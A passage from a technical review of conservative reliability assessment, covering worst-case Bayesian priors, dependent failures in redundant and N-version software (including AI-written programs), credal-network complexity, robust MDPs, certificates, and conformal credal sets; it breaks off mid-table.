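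The result also depends on how much detail the records contain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can override a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. Before any failure occurs, distinguishing the two kinds makes no difference. After one failure, an assessor who knows its kind but has set a lower bound only on the total failure probability permanently loses all confidence, because the permitted priors include one under which a good monitor never makes that error. An assessor who knows only that some failure occurred can regain confidence after a finite number of successes.

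The less detailed record therefore supports the stronger claim. Salako and Muhammad warn that coarse data can make a claim look conservative when it isn't. An assessor can avoid the permanent loss by stating a separate floor for each kind of failure, but each floor needs its own evidence.

### The general form of the worst prior

The two-point prior is the worst for a claim about an upper limit on p, but other claims have different worst priors. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for the expected failure rate to calculate confidence in an upper limit gives a result that is too optimistic.

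Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, proved a general result for another common claim, the probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing. The assessor divides the range of p into intervals and gives each a probability. The worst prior concentrates each interval's probability at a single point, which is an endpoint in all but at most one interval. The search over infinitely many priors then reduces to solving a small set of equations.

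With a uniform prior on p, the probability of failure on a demand, a system needs 4,602 failure-free demands to have a 99 percent chance of 46 further successes. Many other priors give the same probabilities as the uniform prior to p being below 0.000001, between 0.000001 and 0.0001, and above 0.0001. The worst of these requires 46,861 failure-free demands. If one failure occurs, the total rises to 9,229 demands for the uniform prior and 52,320 for the worst prior.

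Both priors place 99.99 percent of their weight above 0.0001. The uniform prior spreads that weight evenly up to 1, while the worst prior concentrates it at about 0.00024, where thousands of demands can pass without a failure. The tenfold difference therefore measures how much the usual Bayesian answer depends on the shape of the uniform prior, which few assessors could defend.

Like the two-point calculation, the theorem requires a belief that the system is imperfect once a failure has occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that with only two intervals, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many successes there have been. They respond to the objection that this is too conservative by noting that the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule it out.

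### When some conditions are more dangerous than others

All these calculations assume that every demand or mile carries the same risk. Suppose a system fails on one easy demand in 100,000 and one hard demand in 1,000, and that half of the demands in service are hard. Its failure probability in service is about 0.0005, five times the target. If all 8,300 test demands are easy, the system has a 92 percent chance of passing, and if it passes, the assessor will be 95 percent confident that it meets the target. As in the earlier storm example, using a set of priors does not help if all of them leave out the differences in conditions.

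Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, makes this criticism with an invented example. Five vehicles drive a total of 500 miles in five kinds of conditions without an accident. Before the test, there is an 82 percent chance that the accident probability is at most 0.003 per mile. Popov reports that conservative Bayesian inference raises that chance to 93 percent. A model that tracks each condition separately lowers it to 76 percent, because the test miles raise the expected share of driving in the most dangerous condition from 10 percent to about 23 percent.

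The example overstates the gap. Popov's 93 percent comes from a formula that treats the 82 percent as confidence in an accident probability of at most 0.001, although the prior gives less than 3 percent probability to values that low. Confidence in a limit of 0.003 would have stayed at 82 percent, just as confidence in the target stayed at 90 percent in the earlier table. The fall to 76 percent also depends on treating the test routes as evidence of where the vehicles will drive, which would be a mistake if engineers had chosen difficult routes on purpose. But the corrected 82 percent is still higher than 76 percent, so Popov is right that a worst case over priors can be too optimistic when the model leaves out driving conditions.

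Popov also objects that the method lowers confidence too much after accidents. With two accidents in the same 500 miles, it gives a confidence of about 0.00003 that the accident probability is at most 0.002, compared with 0.34 from the model with separate conditions. The floor, which Popov set at 0.00001, again causes this.

An assessor can test each condition separately and make a claim that holds for any mix of those conditions, though not for conditions that nobody listed. If there are five conditions and the assessor starts with 90 percent confidence in the goal for each, reaching 99 percent confidence in each target takes about 26,600 failure-free demands per condition, or 133,000 in total. The assessor can then be at least 95 percent confident that the system meets the target in all five conditions, and therefore under any mix of them.

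Successive demands may also depend on each other, for instance when a car meets the same hazard several times in a row. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier studies in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conservative bounds.

### Backup channels and unknown dependence

Adding a backup channel seems to get around the limits of testing. If two channels fail independently, each on one demand in 1,000, both fail together on one demand in a million. Testing the pair directly to that level would take about 3 million failure-free demands. Testing each channel to one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000, so the assumption of independence replaces nearly all of the testing.

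Without that assumption, the two failure probabilities only limit the joint probability to a range. If events A and B have probabilities a and b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because two events cannot happen together more often than either one happens, and it is reached if the second channel fails whenever the first does. The probability that both channels fail can be anywhere from 0 to 0.001. The upper bound is a thousand times the probability for independent channels and equals the probability that a single channel fails.

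A small amount of dependence is enough to invalidate the claim. With a correlation of 0.01 between the two failures, the joint probability is 0.000011, eleven times the figure for independence. Dependence matters much less when a system needs both channels to work, because the probability that at least one fails is between 0.001 and 0.002 whatever the dependence.

Voting among three channels can even be less reliable than using one. Suppose each channel fails with probability 0.001 per demand, and the system fails if at least two channels fail. If the channels fail independently, the system fails about three times in a million demands. But if channels always fail in pairs, and each of the three possible pairs fails with probability 0.0005, the system fails with probability 0.0015. No form of dependence can make this probability higher, because the average number of failed channels per demand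 is 0.003 and every system failure involves at least two.

### Probability boxes

Engineers often need bounds on a quantity, such as a load, not just on a single event. A probability box, or p-box, consists of two curves that give the lowest and highest probability that the quantity is at most x, for every value x. The box contains every distribution whose cumulative curve lies between these two curves.

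Suppose a beam carries two loads. Each is uniformly distributed between 0 and some maximum, and engineers know only that the maximum lies between 0.9 and 1. The probability that a load is at most x then lies between x and x/0.9 (or 1, if that is smaller). These two bounds form the box. The beam breaks if the total load reaches 1.8.

To bound the probability of breaking without assuming anything about dependence, split 1.8 into two parts, x and y. The total can reach 1.8 only if the first load is at least x or the second is at least y. The probability of that is at most the sum of the two separate probabilities:

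P(total ≥ 1.8) ≤ (1 − x) + (1 − y) = 2 − 1.8 = 0.2.

| What engineers assume about the two loads | Highest probability that the beam breaks |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.02 |
| Always equal | 0.1 |
| Nothing | 0.2 |

The worst case occurs when both loads are above 0.8 at the same times but offset each other within that range, so that they add up to exactly 1.8. An analyst who checks only independence and perfect correlation, in which the loads rise and fall together, would miss this case and report half the true upper bound.

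A p-box also loses some of the information the engineers had. The box for each load includes every distribution whose curve lies between its two edges, even those that are not uniform, so it is an outer approximation of what the engineers know.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Engineers have long used redundant hardware, and some proposed doing the same with software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system follows the majority. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, note that real systems already used pairs of programs. If the two programs disagreed, the slat and flap control on the Airbus A310 disconnected, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red. Such a comparison misses any error that both programs make.

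Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 accepted programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

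Each of the 27 programs was right in more than 99 percent of cases, 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent, and six never failed. But several programs failed together much more often than independence would predict, and in some cases eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent at these rates, the chance of eight or more programs failing together even once in a million cases would have been less than 1 in 4,000.

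Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Shared difficulty can make programs fail together even when the teams work entirely independently. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program has a 0.1 probability of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program then has an overall failure probability of 0.001. If two programs fail independently on any given hard input, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which is a hundred times the product of their overall failure probabilities.

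*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Of the 69 programs, written using 23 models and three programming languages, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. When checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

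Changing the model or the language did not remove the overlap. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once, which makes 210 pairs of failing programs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times per million cases, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Ron and colleagues conclude that the technique is useful in practice, and their figures support this for average reliability. But voting helped much less than the traditional calculation predicts. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group of three would have failed about 0.3 times per million, less than a thousandth of the single-program average. Voting actually reduced failures to about a third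 of that average.

### How common-cause models narrow the range

The Fréchet bounds assume no knowledge of why channels fail, but engineers usually have some. Two pumps may share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a design fault. A common-cause model separates failures with a shared cause from those that affect one channel alone.

The simplest version, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both channels, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, then

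P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p².

With p = 0.001 and β between 1 and 10 percent, the joint probability lies between about 0.000011 and 0.0001. The upper end is a tenth of the Fréchet bound but a hundred times the figure for independent channels. Even when shared causes are responsible for only 1 percent of failures, they account for most of the joint probability. Separating the power supplies therefore reduces this probability more than making each pump slightly more reliable.

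| What engineers know about two channels with p = 0.001 | Range for the probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| Nothing about dependence | 0 to 0.001 |
| Failures are not negatively correlated | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| β is between 1% and 10% | 0.000011 to 0.0001 |
| Failures are independent | 0.000001 |

The second row shows that knowing the direction of the dependence does not lower the upper bound. Only a limit on the strength of the dependence does, and to set that limit engineers need records of how often similar channels have failed together. Operators of pumps and valves can collect such records over many years and many plants, but a pair of new programs has no such history. In the 2026 experiment, β was effectively 1 for more than half of the pairs in which both programs failed. Unless joint testing rules out a value that high, the upper bound for two programs is the same as for one.

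## How hard are the bounds to compute?

An analyst can compute a worst case exactly and quickly if the outcomes can be listed and linear constraints define the set of probability distributions. Exact calculation is intractable in general for large networks of uncertain parts, for many control loops, and for plans in which the unknowns are linked. The analyst can still get a valid upper bound by enlarging the set until the problem becomes easy, but may not know how loose that bound is.

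### What counts as hard

Computer scientists count a problem as easy if some method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also yield one for the travelling salesman problem and many others for which none is known. Most researchers believe no such method exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP. NP-hardness describes the worst instances, so many instances of an NP-hard problem may still be quick to solve.

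When there are finitely many outcomes and the credal set is defined by linear constraints, finding a worst-case expectation is a linear program, which is easy to solve. The convex reformulations used in distributionally robust optimization are usually easy too. But the linear program needs an unknown for each outcome, and a system of 30 parts that each work or fail has 2³⁰ outcomes, more than a billion.

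### Credal networks

Analysts describe large systems more compactly with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, called its parents. A table gives each variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. A credal network replaces each distribution in these tables with a credal set. The probability of an outcome is a product of table entries, and the probability of an event is the sum of these products over its outcomes. Finding the event's upper probability therefore means maximizing a sum of products of unknowns, which is not a linear problem.

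*Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá, 2020) gives a theorem that makes an exact search possible. If the local sets are closed, convex and specified separately, some combination of their extreme points attains the bound. With k unknowns that each have two extreme values, there are 2ᵏ combinations, which is about a billion for thirty unknowns. A computer that checks a thousand combinations a second would need about 12 days to check them all, and about 35 years for forty unknowns.

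Whether a shortcut exists depends on the shape of the network and on how independence is defined. Under strong independence, the extreme distributions in the joint set satisfy the network's independence assumptions in the ordinary sense. Epistemic irrelevance requires only that learning the value of one variable leaves the set of distributions for another unchanged, so it allows more joint distributions. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) combines new and earlier results, summarized below.

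| Network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states with noisy readings, predicting the last state | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree (each variable has at most one parent, and no two are joined by more than one path) | NP-hard with three-valued variables, polynomial with two-valued ones | Polynomial |
| At most one path between any two variables | NP-hard with three-valued variables, polynomial with two-valued ones | NP-hard with three-valued variables |
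| Any shape | NP^PP-hard, even with two-valued variables | NP^PP-hard, even with two-valued variables |

The class NP^PP in the last row combines two difficulties. The analyst has to search for the worst combination, and evaluating each one is an ordinary Bayesian network calculation, which is also hard in a general network. If at most one path joins any two variables, only the search is hard.

*Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) describes the polynomial-time algorithm for trees. The algorithm also gives a valid bound under strong independence, because epistemic irrelevance allows every joint distribution that strong independence does.

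### Control loops and plans

Computing the structured singular value μ, which measures how small an error can destabilize a control loop, is also NP-hard. *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (Braatz, Young and colleagues) proved this for real errors and for mixtures of real and complex ones. *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation and related problems* (Toker and Özbay, 1998) proved it for purely complex errors. Some special cases are easy, such as when the matrix describing the known part of the loop has rank one.

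For real errors, Fu showed in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an upper bound within any given multiple of μ, even a multiple that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The proof uses loops that no error can destabilize, for which μ is zero. A bound within a guaranteed multiple of μ would be zero exactly when μ is, and deciding whether μ is zero is NP-hard. For purely complex errors, rescaling gives an upper bound in polynomial time that exceeds μ by at most a factor proportional to the problem's size.

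Engineers can still compute valid bounds despite these theorems, and typical problems may be much easier than the worst ones. In benchmarks by ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, standard methods quickly gave very accurate lower bounds on μ. But a lower bound can understate the danger, so a stability guarantee needs an upper bound.

*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) cites a polynomial-time method for finding the best policy when the set of transition probabilities is convex and rectangular. For non-rectangular sets, *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) cites a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a fixed policy's worst-case value exceeds a given number, even if the set is a convex polyhedron. The proof uses a process with only one action, as *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust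 Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out, so all the difficulty comes from finding the worst transition probabilities.

Grand-Clément used a proof found by ChatGPT to show that evaluating a policy can be hard even if every state and action leads to the same unknown distribution over next states. Earlier papers had treated this case as tractable. If the reward depends on both the current state and the next one, the long-run value contains products of the unknown probabilities.

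Finding the best policy can be hard even with only two possible models. In a construction from *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent faces a series of losses and decides whether to incur each one under the first model or the second. Its worst-case total is the larger of the two sums. With losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the smallest possible worst-case total is 5, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. Finding the best policy is NP-hard because doing so would settle whether a list of whole numbers splits into two equal sums, which is itself an NP-hard problem. The proof covers only deterministic policies. An agent that tosses a fair coin for each loss would incur half the total on average under both models.

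Some safety questions are still hard under rectangularity. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy can keep several costs within their limits in the worst case, even if the transition probabilities for each state and action vary separately. The costs can represent different kinds of harm that a designer wants to limit. Under the same kind of rectangularity, *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimizing worst-case regret is NP-hard.

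### Which way the error goes

An analyst who cannot compute the exact worst case can still search the set of distributions and report the worst one found. This inner approximation may understate the upper probability of harm but cannot overstate it. An outer approximation can only err in the other direction.

Suppose a system has 30 switches in unknown positions and fails in only one of the 2³⁰ combinations. The upper probability of failure is 1, because the switches may be in that combination. A test of a million random combinations has about a 0.1 percent chance of including it, so the test will almost always give an upper probability of zero.

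More sophisticated searches can fail with only two unknowns. Suppose harm occurs if two independent coins of unknown bias land the same way. If their chances of heads are p and q, then

P(harm) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The upper probability is 1, which is reached, for instance, when both coins always land heads. But a search that starts with both chances at one half and changes one coin at a time finds no improvement, because the probability stays at one half. The slope there is zero in both directions, so a gradient search stops too. ApproxLP, a standard method for credal networks, also varies one local distribution at a time. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) describes ApproxLP as an inner approximation.

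Inner methods are still useful for refuting a safety claim, because one distribution that breaks the limit disproves it. The analyst needs an outer bound to support a claim.

Mauá and colleagues give an example in which each of two variables equals 0 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. Under strong independence, the probability that they match is between 0.5 and 0.52. Assuming only epistemic irrelevance turns the calculation into a linear program but widens the range to between 5/11 (about 0.45) and 5/9 (about 0.56). If a match were harmful and its probability had to stay below 0.53, an operator using the wider range would reject a system that meets the limit. Using the wider range could not lead the operator to accept a system that breaks it.

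### Constraint relaxation

*Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) obtains outer bounds for credal networks in three steps.

1. Convert the network into a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the probability of the harmful event.
2. Drop the requirement that an unknown probability has the same value everywhere it appears in the circuit.
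3. Work from the inputs to the output, choosing at each addition the permitted probabilities that give the largest result.

The second step only adds possibilities, so the result is a valid upper bound. The third step takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but a densely connected network may need a very large circuit.

In their example, a severe strain causes at most 10 percent of infections. Patients with this strain test positive half the time and have symptoms with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. A rule gives treatment only if the test and the symptoms agree. They disagree half the time whatever the symptom rate is, so the true upper probability of leaving a severe case untreated is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The relaxed calculation uses a symptom rate of 0.4 for patients who test positive and 0.8 for those who test negative, which gives

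0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07.

The bound depends on the order in which the circuit handles the variables. If it handles symptoms before the test result, the relaxation lets the test's accuracy vary with symptoms instead. In this example that accuracy is known exactly, so the bound falls to the correct value of 0.05.

Wijk and colleagues tested the method on 960 queries from *CREPO* (2021), a collection of 377 small and medium-sized networks, and on a separate network with 70 variables. The times for the upper bound include building the circuit.

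| Test | Time for exact answer | Time for upper bound | Average excess of upper bound over true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 queries | 0.63 seconds | 0.008 seconds | 0.0018 |
| 192 harder queries | Out of memory | 0.008 seconds | At most 0.075 |
| 70-variable network | Out of memory | 291 seconds | At most 0.092 |

Where no exact answer was available, the last column gives the distance to the best lower bound. Trying 30 orderings reduced the figure for the harder queries to 0.053 and took 0.85 seconds. These errors are small for events with a probability near one half, but an excess of 0.0018 is nearly twice a safety limit of 0.001. The benchmark therefore does not show that the method is tight enough for rare harms.

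An older method lets the analyst get tighter bounds by running it longer. In *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assessments* (2012), Cozman, de Campos and colleagues replace each product of unknowns with a new unknown, which gives a linear program and a valid upper bound. They then split the ranges of the unknowns and solve again to tighten the bound. On a network of 37 three-valued variables, the average remaining error was 2.6 percent, though the method failed to solve a few cases.

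### Imprecise probabilistic programming

In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) built a programming language for models of this kind. A program can toss coins with known probabilities and named "Knightian" coins with unknown ones. Knightian coins with the same name share one unknown bias, while those with different names vary separately. The compiler rejects a program that combines two parts using the same name, because the shared name could silently link two unknowns that should be separate.

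In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Setting each probability to its lowest or highest value gives four combinations, and the robot's chance of reaching the goal is between 0.36 and 0.81. If the robot can also move backwards, each move has two unknowns, which gives 16 combinations.

Once compiled, a program supports three calculations:

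- Enumeration checks all 2ᵏ combinations and gives exact bounds.
- Gradient search adjusts the unknowns step by step and gives an inner approximation.
- Interval arithmetic makes a single pass with ranges in place of numbers and gives an outer approximation.

Interval arithmetic is fast, but it ignores the constraint that the chances of heads and tails sum to one, and it can assign different values to the same unknown in different parts of a calculation. In one example, the expected score is exactly 0 for every distribution in the set, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −5 to 5.

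Liell-Cock and Staton compared the running times of three methods on an urn problem with up to 15 colours of ball, which gives 13 unknowns. The time for enumeration grew exponentially, while the other two methods scaled polynomially. But their gradient search stayed accurate only up to nine colours, or seven unknowns.

Another of their results shows why search results need checking. A robot crossing a road scores 10 for reaching the far side, −10 for stopping in the middle and 0 for staying at the start. The paper reports that gradient search found a lowest expected score of 4.5. But the printed probability ranges allow the robot to move forward with probability 0.5 at each of two steps and never move back. It then reaches the far side a quarter of the time and stops in the middle half the time, for an expected score of −2.5. The reported figure may come from a different version of the program,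 but enumerating the 16 combinations would have revealed the mismatch.

### Certificates

A certificate is evidence for an answer that may be hard to find but is easy to check. One bad distribution is enough to show that a system can break its limit, provided that the distribution is easy to evaluate. Showing that no distribution breaks the limit requires a different kind of certificate, which duality provides for linear programs.

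The matching example has a short one. Let a be the probability that both variables are 0, d the probability that both are 1, and b and c the probabilities of the two mismatches. Under epistemic irrelevance, the stated ranges imply

a ≤ b, a ≤ c, d ≤ 1.5b and d ≤ 1.5c.

Doubling each inequality and adding the results gives 4(a + d) ≤ 5(b + c). Since the four probabilities sum to one, b + c = 1 − (a + d), so a + d ≤ 5/9. A solver may have to search for the right multipliers, which are all 2 here, but anyone can check the result by addition. For a control loop, the choice of units plays the same role as the multipliers. Finding good units may take a long search, but checking them at a given frequency only requires computing the amplification of the rescaled matrix.

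With certificates, the analyst doesn't have to trust the solver, which can be complicated, heuristic or faulty, because a small, separate program checks its output. This protects against the calculation errors that can invalidate a robust guarantee. Inner and outer bounds can also be used to check each other, since the true worst case must lie between them. Wijk and colleagues' search for a lower bound stops if it reaches the upper bound, because both are then exact.

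Most researchers believe that some true safety claims about NP-hard problems have no short certificate, and a proof that divides the problem into cases may need exponentially many of them. In a general credal network, checking even a single bad distribution can take a lot of computation. A certificate also does not show that the set contains the true process.

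## How can anyone know that the set contains the truth?

Nobody can prove from data alone that a set contains the true distribution. Analysts can support the claim with physical limits, random samples or experience from several environments, but each requires its own assumptions. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, produces sets that contain the truth with a stated frequency if future cases come from the same source as past ones. Checks during operation can reveal that a set is wrong, but a set that passes them may still exclude the true distribution.

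### The objection and two replies

The main objection to robust guarantees has three premises.

1. A robust bound is sure to hold in the real world only if the true distribution is in the set.
2. The analyst chooses the set, based on a view of what could happen.
3. That view can leave out the true process, just as a single distribution can.

If all three are right, the set can be misspecified too, and the robust guarantee has the same kind of weakness as the one it replaced.

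The first premise can be relaxed to let the truth lie slightly outside the set. If the truth is within a total variation distance d of some member of the set, the true probability of harm is at most the upper probability plus d. But analysts rarely know d, and a d of 0.01 is already ten times a safety limit of 0.001. The one exception to the third premise is the set of all distributions, which must contain the truth but gives only vacuous bounds.

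One reply is that a set needs a weaker assumption than a single model does. *Credal Learning Theory* contrasts this with ordinary statistics, which assumes that one model captures the process perfectly. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, add that a set is never farther from the truth than any one of its members. Both points follow from the definitions, but neither shows how much more likely a set is to contain the truth than a single model is to be correct. If every model in the set leaves out the same factor, such as the weather, the set may fail almost as often as a single model.

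Another reply is that a guarantee should state its assumptions openly. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the probability that a neural network violates a safety requirement when engineers know only roughly how its inputs vary and depend on each other. The bounds hold for every probability model consistent with what the engineers have stated. A reviewer can challenge each stated range separately, which is harder when an analyst has combined them all into one distribution, but an openly stated assumption can still be false.

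The objection is therefore right that every robust guarantee is conditional on its set containing the truth. But this condition is less doubtful for some sets than for others, because some have much better evidence behind them.

### Expert judgement and physical limits

Experts can supply a set for almost any problem, but usually without an error rate. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* says that two to five priors and models of the data are usually enough to hedge against misspecification. That advice doesn't tell a designer how often such a set misses the truth, and Caprio and colleagues themselves call the truth's membership in the set either a strong assumption or one that is very hard to verify. An organization can check its experts by asking them for ranges on quantities that it later measures. If their 90 percent ranges contain the measured value only 60 percent of the time, the organization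 should widen them.

Physical limits are firmer; a tank, for example, cannot spill more than it holds. If spilling the whole tank would be harmless, the upper probability of harm is zero, without any statistics. If a full spill would be harmful, the limit alone gives an upper probability of 1. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, a spill of 50 litres is harmful, and the average spill is at most 1 litre. Markov's inequality then limits the probability of harm to 2 percent, but the figure for the average has to come from data. A physical limit also covers only the mechanism it describes. The maximum force of a robot's motor, for example, does not limit the damage the arm can do if it falls.

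### Confidence regions

A random sample can give a set a known error rate. As in the reliability examples, 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure probability between 0 and 0.001 with 95 percent confidence. The guarantee is weaker if the set has to describe the whole distribution of a quantity instead of one event. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with N independent observations the true cumulative curve lies everywhere within

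√(ln(2/β) / 2N)

of the observed curve, with probability at least 1 − β. This gives a p-box. For 3,000 observations and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 0.025. Even if no observation exceeded the load limit, the p-box allows a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding it, 25 times the figure for the single event. The p-box is valid for every possible limit at once, which is more than most safety claims need. (Wasserstein balls have a similar problem, which gets worse in many dimensions.)

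Both calculations assume that the sample comes from the distribution that the system will meet in service.

### Learning from several environments

An analyst with data from several hospitals or test sites can see how much the distribution varies between them. *Credal Learning Theory* builds a credal set from one data set per environment, then assumes that the set contains the next environment's distribution.

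One of the paper's examples has three outcomes and four data sets. The highest probabilities that the four fitted models assign to the outcomes are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing each by the largest gives upper limits of 0.5, 1 and 0.75, and the credal set contains every distribution within these limits. The division adds a margin, but its size does not depend on how different a fifth environment might be. If all four models gave some harm a probability of zero, its upper limit would also be zero. The paper's alternative is to contaminate each model by a fraction ε. The upper probability of that harm would then be ε, which the analyst chose.

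Another of its constructions can exclude an environment that the analyst has already seen. The first data set contains the values 4, 5 and 6 in equal numbers, and the second contains only 5s and 6s. The method sets the lower probability of each value to its smallest nonzero frequency, so that a value that appeared only once still counts. The lower probability of a 4 is therefore 1/3, and the upper probability of a 5 or a 6 is 2/3, although every value in the second data set was a 5 or a 6. If those values represented harm, the upper bound on the probability of harm would be too low for the second environment.

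The paper's learning bounds show what a correct set is worth. Suppose a learner chooses among 1,000 hypotheses, one of which makes no errors, using 1,000 labelled examples from the new environment. A classical bound limits the chosen hypothesis's error rate, with confidence 1 − δ, to

[ln(number of hypotheses) + ln(1/δ)] / (number of examples).

At 95 percent confidence, this limit is about 1 percent, whatever the distribution. The credal version only has to count the hypotheses that make errors under some member of the set. If there are ten of these, the limit falls to about 0.5 percent. An analyst who doubts the set can use the 1 percent limit instead. Neither limit can be calculated before the system has entered the new environment, because both require examples from it.

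*Credal Learning Theory* leaves a guarantee that the set contains the truth to future work. A simple argument shows how many environments such a guarantee might require. Suppose the environments are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. If an analyst knows the failure rate in N environments, the probability that the next one has a higher failure rate than all of them is at most 1/(N + 1). This bound is 20 percent with four environments, and reducing it to 1 percent requires 99.

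### How conformal prediction builds a credal set

Conformal prediction applies this ranking argument to individual cases. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier use this method to predict, for each case, a set of distributions over the possible labels. They start from cases that many people have labelled, so each case has a distribution of labels.

1. Train a model to predict the label distribution, and set aside n other cases for calibration.
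2. Give each calibration case a score for how wrong the model was, such as the total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, include every distribution whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking. With 500 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 451st score, and the new score is at or below it with probability at least 451/501, just over 90 percent. When it is, the set contains the new case's true distribution. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces large sets. If the threshold were 0.3 and the model gave an outcome a probability of 0.02, the outcome's upper probability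 would be 0.32.

Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They used 500 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Average coverage matched or exceeded the target levels of 80, 90 and 95 percent. At the 80 percent level, the total variation sets for three example pairs took up between 24 and 33 percent of all possible distributions. A model that also predicted its own uncertainty gave sets of 6, 47 and 8 percent for the same pairs, so its sets were smaller for two pairs and larger for the other.

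*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) also reports the promised coverage on 1,000 synthetic cases, 1,947 dermatology cases and 3,000 images, over 20 random seeds.

These experiments drew the calibration and test cases at random from the same collection, which made them exchangeable by design. They confirm that the method works when the cases are exchangeable, but they don't test whether the cases are exchangeable once the system is in use.

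### What the coverage guarantee leaves open

Conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, which is a strong assumption about where the cases come from. Researchers often describe the method as free of distributional assumptions, but it only avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Exchangeability fails if conditions drift, if operators move the system to a new site, or if people change their behaviour in response to the system.

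Coverage is also an average over cases. If the sets miss the truth more often in storms than in calm weather, coverage falls at a stormier site, just as the failure rate rose in the earlier weather example. Caprio and colleagues note that no method of this kind can use a finite sample to guarantee coverage separately for each type of input.

Average coverage can mislead an operator who acts only when the predicted set looks safe. Suppose the set contains the truth in 95 percent of cases and looks safe in 20 percent. The 5 percent of cases in which it misses the truth could all fall within that 20 percent, and a quarter of the sets the operator relied on would then be wrong.

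Another difficulty is that the "true distribution" in these experiments is a distribution of human opinions. If 30 of 100 doctors would call a skin condition high-risk, the set is meant to contain that 30 percent, which may differ from the patient's chance of harm. For most physical risks, an engineer sees only one outcome per situation. Javanmardi and colleagues simulated this by replacing each label distribution with a single random label. In their illustrative case, at 95 percent coverage, the total variation set then included every possible distribution, compared with 6 percent of them when each case had 100 labels.

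### Sets of neural networks

Credal Bayesian deep learning builds its sets without calibration data. The designer chooses several priors and several models of the data, trains a Bayesian neural network for each combination, and treats all the resulting predictions and their mixtures as possible. For a new input, the method outputs a region that should contain the answer with at least the stated probability under every member of the set.

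Caprio and colleagues tested this by predicting the paths of simulated race cars over several future steps. They compared the results with those of an ensemble that averages its networks' predictions into one distribution. The table shows the share of test paths that stayed inside the predicted region at every step.

| Stated probability | Averaged networks | Credal set |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63.8% | 91.4% |
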